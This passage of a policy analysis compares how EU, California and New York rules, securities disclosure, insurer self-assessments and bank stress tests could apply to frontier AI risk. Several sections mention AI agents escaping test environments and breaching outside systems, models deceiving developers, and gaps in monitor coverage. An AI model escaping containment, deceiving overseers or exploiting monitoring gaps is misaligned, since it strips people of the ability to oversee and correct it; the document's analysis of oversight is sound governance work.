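Most of this paperwork does not apply to a model that stays inside the company. Signatories promise to assess models throughout development, with lighter tests along the way, but they have to write a Model Report only for models they put on the market. Anthropic's Model 2 would not need its own report.

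### Whether the law covers tests

The July breach at Hugging Face and Anthropic's three incidents all happened during tests. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers argue this puts the incidents beyond the Commission's reach. The exemption fits IM1, which OpenAI never meant to release, better than it would fit a model already on sale. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports a counterargument from people familiar with the matter, that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Code cannot settle the question because it is voluntary and cannot widen the law behind it.

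The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. On 6 November, the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. By 4 December, according to Bloomberg, the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January.

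The Commission can demand access to a model, order new safeguards or have the model withdrawn. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a yearly turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

### California's quarterly summaries

SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU threshold. Its main duties apply only if the company and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

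The law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets its capability thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages the risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. The law doesn't prescribe a method or require probabilities. Because a company breaks the law if it departs from its own framework, a vague framework is legally safer for the company than a precise one.

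California has stricter rules than the EU for models that stay inside the company. Every three months, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, unless it sets another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only officials who need the information may see them. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly anonymised report on safety incidents, but the law does not require a similar report on internal use.

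Three months between summaries is a long time by the industry's standards. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. If a company uses a model internally for six weeks before release, starting at a random point in a 13-week reporting cycle, there is a 54% chance that the state will receive no scheduled summary during those six weeks.

Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law didn't cover the July breach. Most of the incidents the law lists involve death, injury or a full-scale catastrophe, and the one remaining category is for models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception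 is hard to establish in this case because the agents wrote openly about the breach. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake.

On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered experts to recommend changes, including adding events like the July breach to the definition and having independent organisations verify the assessments that companies file (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026). Two months later, California published broad recommendations for further legislation (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026).

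Only the state's attorney general can sue for violations, and the penalty is at most $1 million for each. That is small for companies of this size, but *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's main purpose as producing evidence about AI risks that governments can use in later policy. The secrecy of the internal-use summaries works against that purpose, because outside researchers cannot learn from them. Some secrecy is hard to avoid, since a full account of a company's weak points would help anyone who wanted to exploit them.

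### What a good filing would contain

SB 53 barely specifies what an internal-use summary must contain. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) proposes a single standard for California, New York and the EU. A company would write a report whenever it deployed a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would argue in it that the deployment was safe. It could usually limit the details to its most capable or most dangerous internal model. The standard covers threats from insiders as well as from the models. The paper suggests that companies send most of the information on insiders to regulators confidentially, which makes sense because publishing it would show a disloyal employee which controls were weak.

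A useful filing on a model like Anthropic's Model 2 would cover what the model can do unaided, which systems it can change, and how many copies run at once. Anthropic has already published some figures of this kind for its main internal platform. A regulator would also need to know how much of the model's activity the monitors cover. If they catch 99% of serious misbehaviour where they run, but run on only 90% of the work, they catch about 89% overall. A company that reported only the 99% figure would therefore mislead the regulator, even though the figure is accurate. Improving the monitors to 99.9% would raise the overall rate to only 90%, while extending the original monitors to 99% of the work would raise it to 98%.

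For the same reason, a filing should list where the usual safeguards are missing. In June 2026, OpenAI's list would have included the evaluations from which its agents later escaped. The filing could also have mentioned the warning signs from May, but only if whoever wrote it had known about them. All this assumes that an evaluation counts as internal use, a term that SB 53 doesn't define.

### New York's final text

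New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill was not specific enough, and signed it in December after the legislature agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments, which brought the law close to California's, on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must publish and follow a framework, and all frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

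The final text of New York's RAISE Act omits the third-party audit requirement and whistleblower protections that earlier drafts contained, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The deadline for reporting incidents stayed at 72 hours.

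The most important difference between New York's law and California's may be the regulator. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will be able to make rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York could therefore make its requirements more detailed without passing another law.

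| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ calculations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations, with the main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers, with the main duties only for large ones |
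| Does internal use count? | Yes, but a model needs its own report only if it goes on the market | Yes, with a summary every three months | Yes |
| Are probabilities required? | Yes, but words are enough | No | No, though the regulator can add rules |
| Who reads the result | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What the public sees | Summaries, where necessary | Frameworks and reports on released models, but not internal-use summaries | Frameworks and transparency reports |
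| First incident report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

### What a listed company tells its investors

Anthropic took on another disclosure duty when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. US securities law requires a company's S-1 to include a "risk factors" section describing the material risks of buying its shares. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The US Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its magnitude. AI risk assessors combine the same two quantities, but in securities law magnitude means the effect on the company.

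The expected harm to the world can be much larger than the expected loss to shareholders, because shareholders cannot lose more than they invested. If a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of going bankrupt because its model causes $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm to the world is $100 billion, but the expected loss to shareholders is only $10 billion. If the damage were $100 trillion, the expected harm would rise to $1 trillion and the expected loss to shareholders would stay the same. Investors therefore have no financial reason to distinguish a disaster that only destroys the company from one that also does much wider damage, whereas making that distinction is the main purpose of Anthropic's Risk Report.

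In September, before Anthropic's filing became public, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* drafted mock risk factors. The first gave no guarantee that the company's products would not cause the collapse of civilisation. It illustrates the difficulty of pricing such an event, after which the share price would be among an investor's smallest concerns.

SB 53 does not count a fall in the value of a company's shares towards the law's $1 billion damage threshold. If a scandal, a lost lawsuit or a cheaper rival halved Anthropic's market value, that loss could not by itself be a catastrophe under Californian law.

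The two documents also tend to err in opposite directions. Warnings in an S-1 help protect a company from investor lawsuits, so its lawyers have reason to list every danger they can think of, and they seldom say how likely any of them is. In a Risk Report, the company has to justify continuing its work, which gives it a reason to be reassuring. Anthropic could therefore warn investors about a danger that its Risk Report rates as "low" without contradicting itself. Comparing the two is more useful for finding omissions than contradictions. If a company warned investors that criminals might use its models for cyberattacks, readers could reasonably ask why its risk assessment had no threat model for such attacks, an omission thezvi criticized in Anthropic's August report.

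Investors also have much stronger legal remedies than the public. If an S-1 contains a material misstatement, people who bought the shares can sue the company for their losses, up to the offering price, without proving that it meant to deceive them. After a large offering, those claims could total billions of dollars. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the state can recover at most $1 million per violation, and a company is not liable for a reasonable statement made in good faith. Anthropic's announcement on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research appeared in its S-1, so both laws plausibly apply to the announcement.

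As a listed company, Anthropic must also publicly report any material changes to its risk factors every quarter. The summaries it sends California of the catastrophic risk from internal use are due about as often but are confidential.

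## How insurers and banks assess their own risks

Large insurers and banks regularly assess their own risks, project them several years ahead and give the results to supervisors, who can ask for the evidence. This is a more developed version of the confidential summaries that California collects from AI companies. AI developers could copy much of the insurers' and banks' procedure. Its central calculations are harder to copy because they measure whether a company can pay for its losses, and most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on other people.

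### The insurer's own assessment

In 2008, the US government rescued the insurance group AIG after heavy losses at AIG Financial Products, a London unit that did not sell insurance. State regulators, who supervise insurance in the US, had little information about the groups that own insurers. In 2011 their association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), introduced the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment, or ORSA. It applies to insurers that take in more than $500 million a year in premiums and to groups that take in more than $1 billion. They file about 300 reports a year, according to NAIC's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment*.

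An insurer must carry out the assessment at least once a year, following a manual from NAIC (2022). The insurer first describes who is responsible for managing risk, how staff identify new dangers, how much risk the company will accept and what limits follow from that. NAIC treats a formal statement of acceptable risk as a foundation of the assessment. None of the twelve AI companies that Stelling and colleagues studied had published a full equivalent.

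The insurer then measures each important risk in normal and stressed conditions. In 2026, NAIC began revising the manual, and Missouri's insurance regulator submitted worked methods, which appear in NAIC's *Joint Meeting of the Group Solvency Issues (E) Working Group* (2026). Suppose an insurer has set aside $500 million to pay claims, the average result of thousands of simulations. If 95% of the simulations are below $650 million, the stressed exposure is the extra $150 million. An insurer that can't run simulations can write about ten scenarios for the next 12 months, treat the most likely one as normal and estimate what each of the others would cost. An insurer can describe risks that are hard to quantify, such as damage to its reputation, in words. NAIC sets no standard stresses because every insurer's risks differ, but the state's insurance commissioner may suggest some.

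The insurer also compares its capital with the amount it needs. Capital is a company's assets minus its debts, so it absorbs losses before policyholders do. The insurer projects both amounts over the period of its business plan, usually one to three years. Suppose it has $2 billion of capital, needs $1.5 billion now, and expects to need $2.1 billion in three years because it plans to sell more policies. It forecasts that it will have $2.3 billion by then in normal conditions, but only $1.9 billion after a bad storm season and a stock market crash. In the second case it would be $200 million short, so it could plan to raise money or grow more slowly.

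The company sends a confidential summary to the regulator and a copy to its board. The chief risk officer, or another responsible executive, signs a statement that the company uses the process it describes and that the board has the report, but does not vouch for the conclusions. Still, the summary should be consistent with what managers and directors see, and the regulator can ask for the internal documents behind it. That makes it harder for a company to give outsiders a more flattering assessment than the one it uses internally. METR found this kind of difference when it compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's section on automated research.

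The draft revision would also have insurers show how much each kind of risk adds to the capital they need, both now and over the period of their business plan. The NAIC says a single total can hide which risks are growing. The American Council of Life Insurers replied that companies usually plan for the total and that splitting it up would probably be "an artificial exercise". NAMIC, which represents property insurers, argued that a key benefit of the ORSA is "the 'Own' part". Insurers have a point, because a company learns little from a table it fills in only for its regulator. But the regulators' worry also applies to AI. In the invented example based on Anthropic's formula, more than four fifths of the expected harm came from one kind of misalignment that nobody had seen, and a single overall rating of "low" would have hidden this.

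Banks have an equivalent, the internal capital adequacy assessment process (ICAAP), and their supervisors run their own stress tests. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026), a research centre in London, recommends running the two at the same time with separate models. If a bank's model shows its capital holding up well in a recession and the supervisor's model shows it nearly running out, the bank and supervisor know to investigate that difference first.

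### An ORSA for an AI developer

AIG's trouble began in a part of the group that few people thought of as insurance. Anthropic and OpenAI have also had failures outside the products that customers use. Anthropic's biological filters were missing from platforms for contractors, and OpenAI's agents escaped from tests. NAIC requires insurers to include in their risk assessments any non-insurance business that poses a material risk to them. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would first have to list every place where its models run, including tests, contractor platforms and training.

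Anthropic's Risk Reports already cover its models as a group, and it publishes them more often than insurers file ORSAs, but they don't include a projection over several years. A developer has no obvious equivalent of capital to project, but it can compare the date when it will need a protection with the date when the protection will be ready. Suppose it expects that in 12 months it will have a model that needs much stronger security against theft, and that this security will take 10 months to build. In normal conditions it has two months to spare. If AI research speeds up and the model arrives in six months, the security will be four months late. Knowing this, the company could start building earlier or plan to delay the model. This calculation needs no estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, which makes it one of the easiest parts of the ORSA to adopt.

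A yearly risk report to the board would also help AI developers. Anthropic's policy requires board approval in particular circumstances. An insurer's directors get the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) every year whatever it concludes, so they can see a risk growing before anyone asks them to approve it.

Regulators can let insurers choose which stress scenarios to test in their Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) partly because separate rules set a minimum level of capital. If an insurer's capital falls too low, the regulator can intervene even if the ORSA is reassuring. AI developers face no comparable minimum. California enforces whatever framework a company has written, and signatories of the EU's Code decide for themselves which risks are acceptable. An ORSA for AI developers would be useful without a minimum, but it would leave the most important decision, how much risk to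 accept, to the company.

### A bank stress test, forwards and backwards

In a supervisory stress test, the regulator describes a hypothetical recession, uses a model to estimate each bank's losses, works out how the bank's capital would change, and compares the lowest level of capital with a minimum. In the US Federal Reserve's 2026 scenario, unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by 30% and commercial property prices by 39%, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed* (2026).

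The following bank is invented. It has $120 billion of loans and $12 billion of capital. Regulators count safe loans at less than their full value, so its "risk-weighted assets" are $100 billion and its capital ratio is 12%. The minimum in this example is 6%. The model predicts these losses over a three-year recession:

| Loans | Amount | Share that default | Share of those loans lost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
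| Mortgages | $80 billion | 10% | 30% | $2.4 billion |
| Credit cards | $10 billion | 20% | 80% | $1.6 billion |
| Commercial property | $30 billion | 20% | 50% | $3.0 billion |
| Total | $120 billion | | | $7.0 billion |

The bank still earns money during the recession, which offsets part of the damage.

| Year | Losses | Earnings before losses | Capital at year end | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
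| 1 | $3.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $10.0 billion | 10% |
| 2 | $3.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $7.0 billion | 7% |
| 3 | $0.5 billion | $1.0 billion | $7.5 billion | 7.5% |

The ratio falls no lower than 7%, so the bank passes. If it had failed, the regulator would normally have made it build up capital by paying out less to shareholders, as the law professor Judge explains in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a study for Microsoft.

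A reverse stress test starts from a failure and works backwards to what could cause it. This bank fails if it loses another $1 billion by the end of the second year. That would happen if about 27% of its commercial property loans defaulted instead of 20%, or if it lost 42.5% of the value of defaulted mortgages instead of 30%. A $1 billion fraud in the middle of the recession would have the same effect, although it has nothing to do with unemployment or house prices. Working backwards also leads to failures that the original test could not show, such as customers withdrawing deposits faster than the bank can raise cash.

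Nagaraj and Lee (2026), economists in the Federal Reserve System writing in a personal capacity, argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that this approach is most useful when analysts cannot list the dangerous scenarios in advance. They consider this the usual situation with AI agents.

Anthropic's contractor gap shows how a developer could do the same calculation. In the earlier invented example, 100 people a year sought help with a biological weapon, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of success without filters, and filters cut the yearly risk to 0.05%. If the company had decided to accept no more than 0.1%, it would reach that limit if the filters stopped only 90% of the risk, if twice as many people tried, or if five more such people found a way to use the model without filters. A single forgotten platform could be enough to cause the last of these. Staff who had done this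 exercise in January 2026 would have had a reason to ask where the filters were not running, and could have found the contractor platforms three months earlier.

The calculation works only because the example includes a risk tolerance. A bank's capital minimum defines failure, but an AI company that has published no tolerance has no agreed definition of failure to work back from. It can still start from a described disaster and look for the causes, but it can't calculate how close it is to failure.

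### Do stress tests work?

The first US tests took place in early 2009, during the financial crisis, which helped regulators because they could base the scenario on hardships the economy was already suffering. Judge also emphasises that Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to support any bank that failed the test and could not raise enough money privately. Regulators hesitate to publish bad news about a bank if they cannot contain the consequences, so having this money available allowed them to be strict. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, likewise said in a speech (Federal Reserve, 2025) that the government's support had played a big role in the test's success.

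Judge credits the 2009 tests with providing credible information about the banks and helping the recovery. Bank share prices also moved unusually when the results came out, which suggests that investors learned something. It is hard to know how much the tests contributed to the recovery, since the government was also guaranteeing banks' funding and lending heavily. It is harder still to show that later tests have prevented a crisis, because crises are rare and the banks that passed might have survived anyway.

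Stress testing has also clearly failed at times. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the giant US mortgage companies, passed their regulator's stress test before the crisis and then needed a $191 billion rescue. The regulator had never updated the data behind its model, and its harshest scenario assumed a smaller fall in house prices than actually occurred. In 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank failed after interest rates rose. *Stressing the Stress Tests* (2025) calls those rate rises predictable and notes that smaller regional banks do not face the annual test. The test might have missed the problem anyway, because interest rates stayed very low in the Federal Reserve's main scenario for 2022.

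A good result can also come from the scenario. In 2026, all 32 banks passed. The Federal Reserve (2026) projected that they would absorb nearly $708 billion in losses in the scenario and that their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2%. American Banker reported that this was the smallest fall since the Federal Reserve reformed the test in 2020. The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test* (2026) attributed it to the scenario's higher interest rates, which help banks' earnings, and found no improvement in the quality of their loans. The result also had little effect, because the Federal Reserve had decided not to calculate new capital requirements from the tests until 2027.

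Regulators also disagree about how much banks should know about stress tests in advance. The Federal Reserve is making its test more transparent. The Systemic Risk Centre generally favours disclosure but warns that banks can exploit it, for example by buying assets whose risks the regulator's model underestimates. The danger is greater in AI, where a model may have seen the test material in training or may recognise the test. Zero Energy, the simulated network that AISI built in-house, is probably the closest thing AI has to a supervisor's stress test, but it measures what a model can do and has no pass mark.

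The lesson from 2009 is hard to apply to AI, because a regulator might hesitate to announce that a company's model was dangerous if nobody could do anything about it. The European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the market, which helps if the developer still controls it. But once thieves have copied a model's weights, no public fund could remedy the problem as $700 billion did for the banks.

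### From expected loss to expected harm

Each row of the loan table uses a formula that banks apply to all their lending:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

Exposure is how much borrowers owe when they default, and loss given default is the share of it that the bank never recovers. For the mortgages, 10% × 30% × $80 billion is $2.4 billion. In an ordinary year, the default rate might be 1% and the loss given default 20%, for an expected loss of $160 million. The bank can cover that by charging slightly more interest. Capital covers losses beyond the expected amount, and international rules set it high enough to cover credit losses in all but the worst year in a thousand.

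Anthropic's misalignment formula has the same structure. So does a version for AI agents by Nagaraj and Lee.

| Bank loan | Anthropic's August report | Nagaraj and Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of default | Probability that the misalignment occurs | Probability that an agent takes a harmful action |
| Exposure at default | Harm if it occurs | Blast radius: how many systems, accounts or records the action can reach |
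| Loss given default | Share of the harm left unmitigated | Severity, reduced if staff detect and repair the damage |

Nagaraj and Lee's version, unlike Anthropic's, includes the length of the task. If an agent has a probability *h* of doing something harmful at each step, the probability that it does so at least once in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. With a one-in-10,000 chance per step, an agent has about a 1% chance of causing harm if it takes 100 steps before anyone checks its work, and a 63% chance if it takes 10,000. A company that lets its agents work unsupervised for longer is therefore taking more risk even if the model hasn't changed.

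Banks estimate the inputs to their risk formula from thousands of defaults every year, though even they struggle to predict their rarest losses. Anthropic has no record of severe misalignment to draw on, so the same formula gives a much less reliable answer.

Nagaraj and Lee also warn against multiplying averages when the quantities rise together, which bankers call wrong-way risk. Suppose misalignment, if it occurs, is equally likely to be crude or skilful. Without safeguards, a crude model would do 10 units of harm and a skilful one 1,000. Safeguards would let through 10% of the crude model's harm and 90% of the skilful one's. Multiplying the average harm (505) by the average share let through (50%) gives about 250 units, but the correct average is about 450, because most of the harm comes from the skilful model, which safeguards mostly fail to stop. Anthropic's formula would give the correct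 answer if the share were weighted by harm, which would raise it to 89%. But someone asked what share "typically" gets through would probably give a figure closer to 50%. In Nagaraj and Lee's own simulation, which also uses illustrative numbers, the correct figure was 2.1 times the product of the averages.

### Solvent and still dangerous

Suppose an AI model has a one-in-2,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. A rule that requires enough capital to cover losses in all but the worst one-thousandth of years would require none for this disaster, because it is too rare. Some regulators and insurers use a stricter measure, the average loss in the worst cases. The disaster happens in half of the worst one-thousandth of years, so the average loss in those years is about $5 trillion, far more than any company could hold in capital.

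The company could also pass any test of its own finances while the danger grew, because its shareholders lose nothing more once a disaster exceeds a certain size. A developer with no debt and $100 billion in cash might be one of the most solvent companies in the world and also one of the most dangerous. Governments regulate banks because their failures hurt outsiders, but that harm comes mainly from banks being unable to pay what they owe. Keeping a bank solvent therefore protects its depositors, but an AI developer's solvency does little to stop someone from using its model to make a weapon.

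Nagaraj and Lee give three reasons AI has no equivalent of capital. Harms such as a data leak, an unlawful act and an injury have no common unit, so nobody can hold one reserve against their sum. Safeguards also aren't interchangeable. A dollar of capital can cover any loss, but a company can't use spare human reviewers to restore deleted data. Finally, some harm is irreversible, such as a death, which money can legally compensate a family for but can't undo.

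They conclude that only prevention, such as making it impossible for an agent to take the dangerous action, can deal with irreversible harm, and that spending more on detection or on reversing mistakes will not help. Their proof assumes that reviewers cannot stop an irreversible action before it happens, which is too pessimistic for some systems. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, a monitor checks each action before it runs, so detection there can work as prevention. The assumption fits the July breach better, because OpenAI had no monitor reading the agents' reasoning and its alarm came after the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems.

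Insurance could make developers pay for more of the harm they might cause. A company that could never pay the damages it might owe, which lawyers call "judgment-proof", has less incentive to be careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes requiring the leading AI companies to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. A company could not meet this requirement simply by setting up its own insurer. Ideally, the companies would all use one specialised insurer that they owned jointly. Each would then help pay for the others' accidents, and so would have a reason to want the others inspected.

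Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced policies to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. Coverage is also limited. If a policy covered $50 billion, the public would still bear more than 99% of the damage from a $10 trillion disaster. The main benefit would come from the insurer's inspections and pricing before any disaster.

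### Supervising AI developers like banks

If a company's finances are a poor guide to how dangerous it is, a supervisor needs to examine its models and safeguards directly. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes that governments supervise these companies much as they supervise banks. Bank supervisors can read internal documents, interview employees at any level, examine new products before launch and require changes, without waiting for a bank to break a specific rule. Wills proposes legislation that would forbid companies from training models with more than a certain amount of computing power unless they accept supervision. Supervisors could start by collecting information and spreading good practice, and later delay releases or revoke licences if they found serious risks. They could also examine models that a company uses only internally.

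This would fill a gap that an ORSA leaves. The OpenAI leaders who handled the July outage could not have reported May's warning signs because they did not know about them. A supervisor might have learned of the signs, but only by talking to the team that noticed them.

Wills acknowledges that supervisors may become too deferential to companies that could offer them much higher salaries, that their discretion could lead to arbitrary decisions, and that companies may not know how to comply. Wills also notes that a government office holding the secrets of every leading AI company would be a prime target for hackers. The full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, and that AI is such a case. Banking is a mixed precedent. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's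 collapse blamed both the bank's managers and the Fed's own supervisors, who had been slow to act on weaknesses they knew about.

Supervising each company separately may also miss risks that several companies share. Suppose 1,000 businesses each run AI agents that have a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. If the agents use unrelated models, about ten businesses will have a failure each year, and the others can help them recover. If all the agents use the same model and a fault in it affects them all, all 1,000 businesses will fail together about once in 100 years, which is still an average of ten a year. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that policymakers should limit dependence on any one model before a problem occurs.

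*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis, to AI companies. A government clearing house would collect the companies' reports of dangerous abilities and security failures and pass them to expert groups with response plans ready. If one company found a way around its model's safeguards, the others would hear of it before attackers tried the same method on them. Mehta also proposes measuring each internal model in three ways to determine how strictly the company must control it.

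The first is "effective compute-at-risk", which multiplies the computing power used to train the model by two factors between 0 and 1. One factor is for how independently the model can act, and the other is for how many systems and users it can reach. An internal model that took 10²⁷ calculations to train, with an independence of 1 and a reach of 0.2, would score 2 × 10²⁶. An older public model that took 2 × 10²⁶ calculations, with an independence of 0.5 and a reach of 1, would score half as much.

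Mehta also counts the hours experts have spent trying to break the model, giving more weight to independent testers and to those with fuller access. Under Mehta's provisional weights, an hour with only the public interface counts for a fifth of an hour with full access to the model's internals. If the company's own staff are weighted at 0.3 because they aren't independent, 1,000 hours of their work with full access counts as 300 hours, while 1,000 hours by outsiders using the public interface counts as only 200. A company therefore could not get much credit for inviting outside testers but giving them little access. The remaining measure is a score for how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

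A worse score would mean stricter isolation, fewer tools for the model, slower rollout and more audits. These measures would replace capital, so Mehta's scheme avoids the problem of paying for a catastrophe in advance. Rules would tighten for everyone when AI abilities were advancing unusually fast, as bank rules can when lending booms, and the most important companies would face extra requirements. Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary trial in the US, because neither agency that would run it has the power to demand such reports.

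The compute-at-risk formula can seriously understate the risk from a model that is supposed to be isolated. If staff put the internal model in a sealed test environment and set its reach at 0.01, its score falls to 10²⁵, a tenth of the older public model's. The models behind the July breach were also supposed to be sealed off, so they could have scored low just before they broke out. Mehta proposes a minimum reach for very capable models, which helps only if it is high enough to account for the chance that the isolation fails.

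Mehta also measures independence and reach relative to the most advanced and widely used systems in the industry. If a competitor built an agent twice as independent, the internal model's independence factor would fall from 1 to 0.5 and its score would halve, though the model would be as dangerous as before. Marginal risk has the same problem. Mehta wants the scale to move with the industry, but a supervisor could avoid this effect by fixing the scale to a particular year. OpenAI does something similar with its 2021 baseline for biological weapons.

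## How banks tried to measure rare operational losses

Mehta's scheme would regulate AI developers without estimating how often catastrophes will happen. For about a decade, large banks tried to estimate how often their own rarest losses would happen. In 1995, a rogue trader bankrupted Barings, a British bank, with bets on Asian markets that he hid from its managers. People at the time could not classify such losses as credit risk, which comes from bad loans, or market risk, which comes from price movements, and the industry began to speak of operational risk (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2016, *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*). The term now covers losses from failed processes, people or systems and from outside events, including fraud, hacking, computer failures and lawsuits.

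The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors that sets international standards, required banks to hold capital against these losses under its Basel II rules. A bank could calculate the amount with a simple formula, such as 15% of its average yearly income, or with its own model if its supervisor approved. Using its own model was called the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA), and US regulators required it for the largest banks.

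### The worst year in a thousand

The rules in the Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019) required a bank to hold enough capital to cover its operational losses in all but the worst year in a thousand, the same standard that applied to loans. The bank could choose its own model but had to use four kinds of evidence: its own losses over at least five years, losses at other banks, scenarios in which experts described severe losses, and indicators of how well its controls worked, such as audit findings.

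Most banks used the loss distribution approach. They sorted losses by business line and type of event, and for each group they modelled the number of losses in a year separately from the size of each loss. A computer then simulated a year by randomly drawing a number of losses and a size for each, and added up the sizes. It repeated this for, say, a million years, and the bank found the yearly total that was exceeded in only 0.1% of them.

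Yearly losses are easier to estimate when they have a "heavy tail", meaning that a few events are vastly larger than the rest. *Understanding Operational Risk Capital Approximations* (2013) explains that one enormous event usually accounts for a disastrous year, so a disastrous yearly total is about as likely as a disastrous single loss. An analyst can therefore ignore the smaller losses and estimate only the size of the largest.

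Suppose a bank has ten losses above $1 million in an average year. In a thousand years it would have about 10,000 of them, so the loss it must prepare for is the one that only one in 10,000 exceeds. To find it, the analyst needs a curve for the sizes. A common choice is the Pareto distribution, in which the share of losses larger than *x* million dollars is *x*^−*α*. The number *α* is the tail index, and a lower index means more giant losses. Setting the share to one in 10,000 gives:

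thousand-year loss = $1 million × 10,000^(1/*α*)

| | Tail index 1.5 | Tail index 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $3 million | $11 million |
| Losses above $10 million expected in ten years | 3 | 8 |
| Losses above $100 million expected in ten years | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Thousand-year loss | $0.46 billion | $4.3 billion |

A small change in the index multiplies the capital requirement by nine. The shortcut causes little of the error here. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) describes a correction that adds the average of the year's other losses. It raises the first figure by about $30 million and the second by about $110 million. An error in the number of losses also matters little. If the bank really had 12 losses a year instead of ten, the first figure would rise by only 13%.

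A bank cannot tell from a short record which index is right. If it collected 100 losses over ten years and estimated an index of 1.3, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.05 to 1.55, and the capital requirement could be anywhere from $0.4 billion to $6.4 billion. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many losses, or 40 years of records. The uncertainty is even greater than these figures suggest, because the usual interval is generally valid only for large samples. Larsen (2015), in *Operational Risk Models and Maximum Likelihood Estimation Error for Small Sample-Sizes*, notes that banks rarely have large samples of operational losses.

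The invented bank is not an extreme case. *Bank Capital for Operational Risk* (Ames, Schuermann and Scott, 2015) describes a real US bank, its identity disguised, whose model fitted its loss data about equally well whether the required capital was $500 million, $1 billion or $5 billion. Many banks had only 10 to 15 years of data to estimate a loss expected once in a thousand years.

### Other banks' losses

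Banks tried to make up for their short records by pooling them. The largest pool, the Operational Riskdata eXchange (ORX), had 65 member firms in 20 countries and about 350,000 recorded losses when Ames and colleagues wrote. To protect its members, ORX removed the description of each event and shared little more than the size, region, business line and type of the loss.

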